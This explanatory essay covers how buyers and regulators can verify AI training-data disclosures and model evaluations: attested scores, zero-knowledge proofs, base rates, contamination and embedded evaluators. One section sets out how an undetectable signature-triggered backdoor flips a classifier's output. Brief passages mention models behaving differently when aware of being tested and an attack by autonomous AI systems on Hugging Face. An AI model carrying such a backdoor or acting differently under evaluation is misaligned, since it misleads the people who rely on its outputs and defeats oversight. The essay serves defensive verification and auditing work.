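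California's defense of its disclosure law suggests that the summaries may not reveal much. In a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta describes "important factual information that will help consumers decide" which model to use. But the state also argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't named a secret it would have to reveal. A more general summary is easier to defend against a trade-secret claim but less likely to help an author find out whether a developer paid for a book.

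### Why the developer chose the data

More detailed summaries would not satisfy every critic. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset does little to explain why it is there. Developers make many decisions as they go along, such as which web pages to collect first and what to filter out. When they document the dataset afterwards, they tend to describe a neat sequence of steps, so readers cannot see where someone could have objected or chosen differently.

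To establish whether a copy was licensed, a receipt or a contract is more useful than an account of the developer's reasons. Orr's argument is stronger on the question of who should answer for the decision. In *Bartz*, internal messages that the plaintiffs obtained through the lawsuit showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and that the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books for legal reasons. Judge Alsup did not base his fair-use decision on bad faith, but he noted that it would matter in deciding whether any infringement was willful, which can greatly increase the damages.

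## Whether the model can do what is claimed

Even if every patient consented, the hospital still needs to know whether the model can find pneumonia. The firm claims 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity. A computer can measure both figures by running the model on test images, so the hospital doesn't have to take the firm's word for them. A machine can run the test and sign the result:

(model file, test code, test set) → score

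An attested evaluation of this kind includes the hashes of all three inputs, so the firm can't invent the score or report a better model's score as its own. But the score comes from a past computation, and the hospital wants to know how well the model will read future patients' X-rays.

### Running the test in secure hardware

The firm doesn't want an auditor to copy its model. The auditor doesn't want the firm to see the test images, because the firm could then train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this by having both load their files into secure hardware:

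1. The machine starts a published program and signs a report of what it has loaded, along with a new public key.
2. The firm and the auditor check the report, then use the key to encrypt the model, the test code and the test data.
3. The machine decrypts the files, runs the test and releases only the total score.
4. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the files to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

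The prototype ran on Amazon's secure servers and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because these servers had no graphics processors, the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could cut the cost to about five times normal. An X-ray classifier is usually much smaller and reads each image in one pass, so the firm could probably afford the test even without graphics processors.

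The servers also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the compressed version audited and serve customers the full one, with an attestation that the compressed version was made from the full one. Even a sound attestation of this kind wouldn't show that the two versions perform equally well.

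### Proving the score without secure hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier does not have to trust the maker of the hardware. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) generated a separate proof for each of a model's answers. Every proof contains a hash of the model's parameters, so a verifier can confirm that one model gave all the answers and then calculate the score, without seeing the parameters.

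In 2024, proofs of a model's answers worked only for tiny models. Proving one answer took 3.1 seconds for an image network with 19,800 parameters and about 46 minutes for a language model with 250,000 parameters. Checking the language model's proof took under three seconds.

Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a 150,000-token test would take about 23 minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. A "mixture of experts" (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the proof is easier than the total parameter count suggests.

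| System | Model | Parameters | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds per answer |
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per answer |
| Attestable Audits (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 8 billion | 1.84 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 110 tokens per second |

Proving time is therefore becoming less of an obstacle to attested scores, but faster proofs don't make the tests any better. South and colleagues write that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

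### When 94% means 14%

Suppose the firm gives the hospital a flawless proof of both 94% figures. The hospital then uses the model to screen 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have pneumonia. The model flags 94 of the 100 who are ill and 594, or 6%, of the 9,900 who aren't. Only 94 of the 688 flagged patients, or about 14%, have pneumonia.

With *p* for the share of patients who are ill, the general formula is:

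correct share of positives = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

| Patients with pneumonia | Positive readings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

Developers often test on sets with many sick patients, because a set in which 1% of patients were sick would need 10,000 images to include 100 cases. If half of the firm's test patients had pneumonia, 94% of the positive readings in the test were correct. A buyer who expected 94% in a screening program would be badly wrong, even though every number in the signed statement was exact.

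The model could still help a hospital decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, because only six of the 9,312 patients who test negative have pneumonia. But a hospital that treated every positive reading as a diagnosis would give antibiotics to 594 people who didn't need them. The firm's statement should therefore include the share of sick patients in the test set, and the hospital should redo the calculation with the share among its own patients.

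The 94% is also less certain than it looks. If the model found 94 of 100 sick patients in the test, its sensitivity among similar patients could plausibly be between about 87% and 98%. Finding 940 of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 92% to 95%. Neither range accounts for differences between the test patients and the hospital's own, such as milder illness or an older X-ray machine.

### Test questions seen in training

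A model can score well on a test by having trained on the answers. Suppose 40% of the sick patients in the firm's test set were also in its training set, and the model gets all of them right. If its sensitivity for new patients is 90%, the test will show:

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 90% = 94%

This problem helped to end the usefulness of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software bugs. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the tasks in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A reader of a signed score therefore couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low.

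Attestation can help considerably with contamination. If the firm has a sound record of its training data, a program can find exact copies of test images by comparing hashes. It would miss a second scan of the same patient, so the firm should also list patients under code numbers. Better still, the firm can log the hash of its finished model on March 1, and the hospital can test that model on X-rays taken afterwards, which cannot have been in the training data.

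The firm may also have chosen its model by looking at the test results. Suppose it trains 20 models that each read 92% of X-rays correctly, and tests them all on the same 500 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best will probably score about 94% by luck. The proof for that model would be valid, and the firm would not have to disclose the other 19 results. Testing the chosen model on new images would remove this advantage too.

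### Tests that measure something else

A test may use new questions and correct answers and still measure an ability the buyer doesn't need, as with the classifier that recognizes chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

Suppose two language models tie on an index that averages many benchmarks. A company then grades both on tasks from its own projects, and one averages 82% and the other 65%. Both results could be accurate, because the index may include skills the company never uses and leave out some it needs.

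A company with different tasks might find a smaller gap or the opposite order, so a hospital can't rely on a general score. A buyer who needs one kind of work done learns more from a modest test of that work than from an index that averages many other kinds.

Most scores also leave out consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, has 544 prompts that people find easy, in 136 families of four similar prompts. Given several tries, the 18 models in the study could solve nearly all of them. But they were substantially inconsistent when the researchers repeated a prompt or slightly changed its surface details.

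A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time would get all four in a family right only about 89% of the time, if its errors are unrelated. The lower figure is the relevant one for a user who needs every answer to be right. The inconsistency in the study was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little. The prompts weren't X-rays, so the results don't carry over to the firm's model, but the hospital could use the same method by cropping or brightening each test image slightly, running the model again, and counting how often the reading changes.

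### A different model in use

A score is no help if the hospital's patients get a different model from the one tested. If the hospital installs the model on its own computers, it can hash the file and compare the result with the attested hash. It should also check the settings. A classifier typically gives each image a number between 0 and 1, and the firm chooses the cutoff above which the reading is "pneumonia". Raising the cutoff after the test would reduce false alarms but miss more sick patients, without changing the model file. The attestation must therefore cover the cutoff and the program that prepares the images.

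Many customers never receive the file, because they send their data to the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't check which model answered them. A service that passes requests on to several models could secretly substitute a cheaper one, and an attacker could tamper with the answer on its way to the user. FlashProve is meant to let the provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. If the hospital finds the same commitment in the attested score and the proof of a reply, it knows that the tested model analyzed its X-ray.

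Proving every reply takes a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest that customers ask for proofs of only some replies, after receiving them. Suppose the firm uses a cheaper model for 5% of the hospital's X-rays. If the hospital picks 60 readings at random and demands proofs, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one that the firm can't prove. This works only if the firm doesn't learn which readings the hospital has picked until it has delivered them all.

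Schnabl and colleagues handle this problem with secure hardware. The machine that serves customers runs a model only if the model's hash matches the audited one, and it signs each reply together with the audit score.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A firm could also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer when the input contains a secret signal. Testers find some backdoors, but Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that others are practically impossible to find.

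Their first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The model treats a small part of the input, such as the faintest details of certain pixels, as a possible signature on the rest:

If Verify(public key, rest of image, hidden part) = yes → give the opposite answer

Otherwise → give the normal answer

Whoever holds the secret key can make an invisible change to any X-ray that switches the altered model's output from "pneumonia" to "normal". A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the rule, so finding even one image on which the clean and altered models disagree is as hard as breaking the signature method. The two models would therefore get the same attested scores on any test set that people could realistically assemble. Even a tester who had seen several triggered images couldn't make a new one.

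The proof assumes only that secure signature methods exist, but it applies only to testers who submit images and read the model's answers. Someone who could examine the model file might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the file. It applies to certain simple methods in which software draws many of the model's numbers at random and trains only the rest. A malicious trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern in it. A tester with the complete model and all the training data can't detect the difference in any practical amount of time if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for deep networks like those developers normally use for X-rays.

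"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Its constructions justify the slightly narrower conclusion that no method can detect every backdoor. A carelessly planted backdoor may still be detectable.

An attestation about the training run can support a performance claim that no amount of testing the finished model could. A sound proof of the run would expose the first construction, because the stated updates wouldn't produce the signature check. The second construction would still pass if the trainer could choose the random numbers. To prevent this, the hospital and the firm could each contribute a secret number and derive all the randomness from a hash of the two, so that the firm could no longer choose the pattern.

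A model may also behave differently during tests without anyone planning it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, lists models' awareness of being tested among the limits of outside evaluations. It adds that testing only the final version couldn't have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the hosting site Hugging Face. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

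### Evaluators inside the company

Two leading developers began to allow this in 2026. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

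METR had been studying since August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no benchmark measures directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR, which took no payment, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

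OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic:

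| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal data and staff interviews | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers | A handful of models, internal tests and transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
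| Other limits | | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what employees say | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| What evaluators may disclose | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program but finds it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,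 promised in September.

If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safety test failed, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which statements become evidence. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to give an attestation.

### What a reader inside can add

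METR's work at Anthropic revealed a difference between the company's public and private reports that no signature could have shown. In a public report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read the private version of the report, which was less certain. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

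Anthropic could have signed both the public and non-public versions of its Risk Report, and both signatures would have been valid. A reader needed access to both to notice how much doubt the public version left out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

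Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check how it reached them. By contrast, anyone can verify the computation behind a signed score, but that doesn't establish whether the test was a good one.

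A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of December 4 because the redacted material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

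If METR published a hash of the unredacted report, the committee could confirm that a copy it received later was the one METR had finished in November. The committee would still have to judge the evidence for itself, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The X-ray firm could do something similar on a smaller scale by letting a statistician and a radiologist chosen by the hospital spend a week in its offices. They could find out how many models the firm tried before it picked this one, which patients it left out of the test and why, and whether its engineers would trust the model with their own X-rays. The firm might insist on keeping its methods secret, but the hospital should require that the visitors be free to report every question the firm refused to answer.
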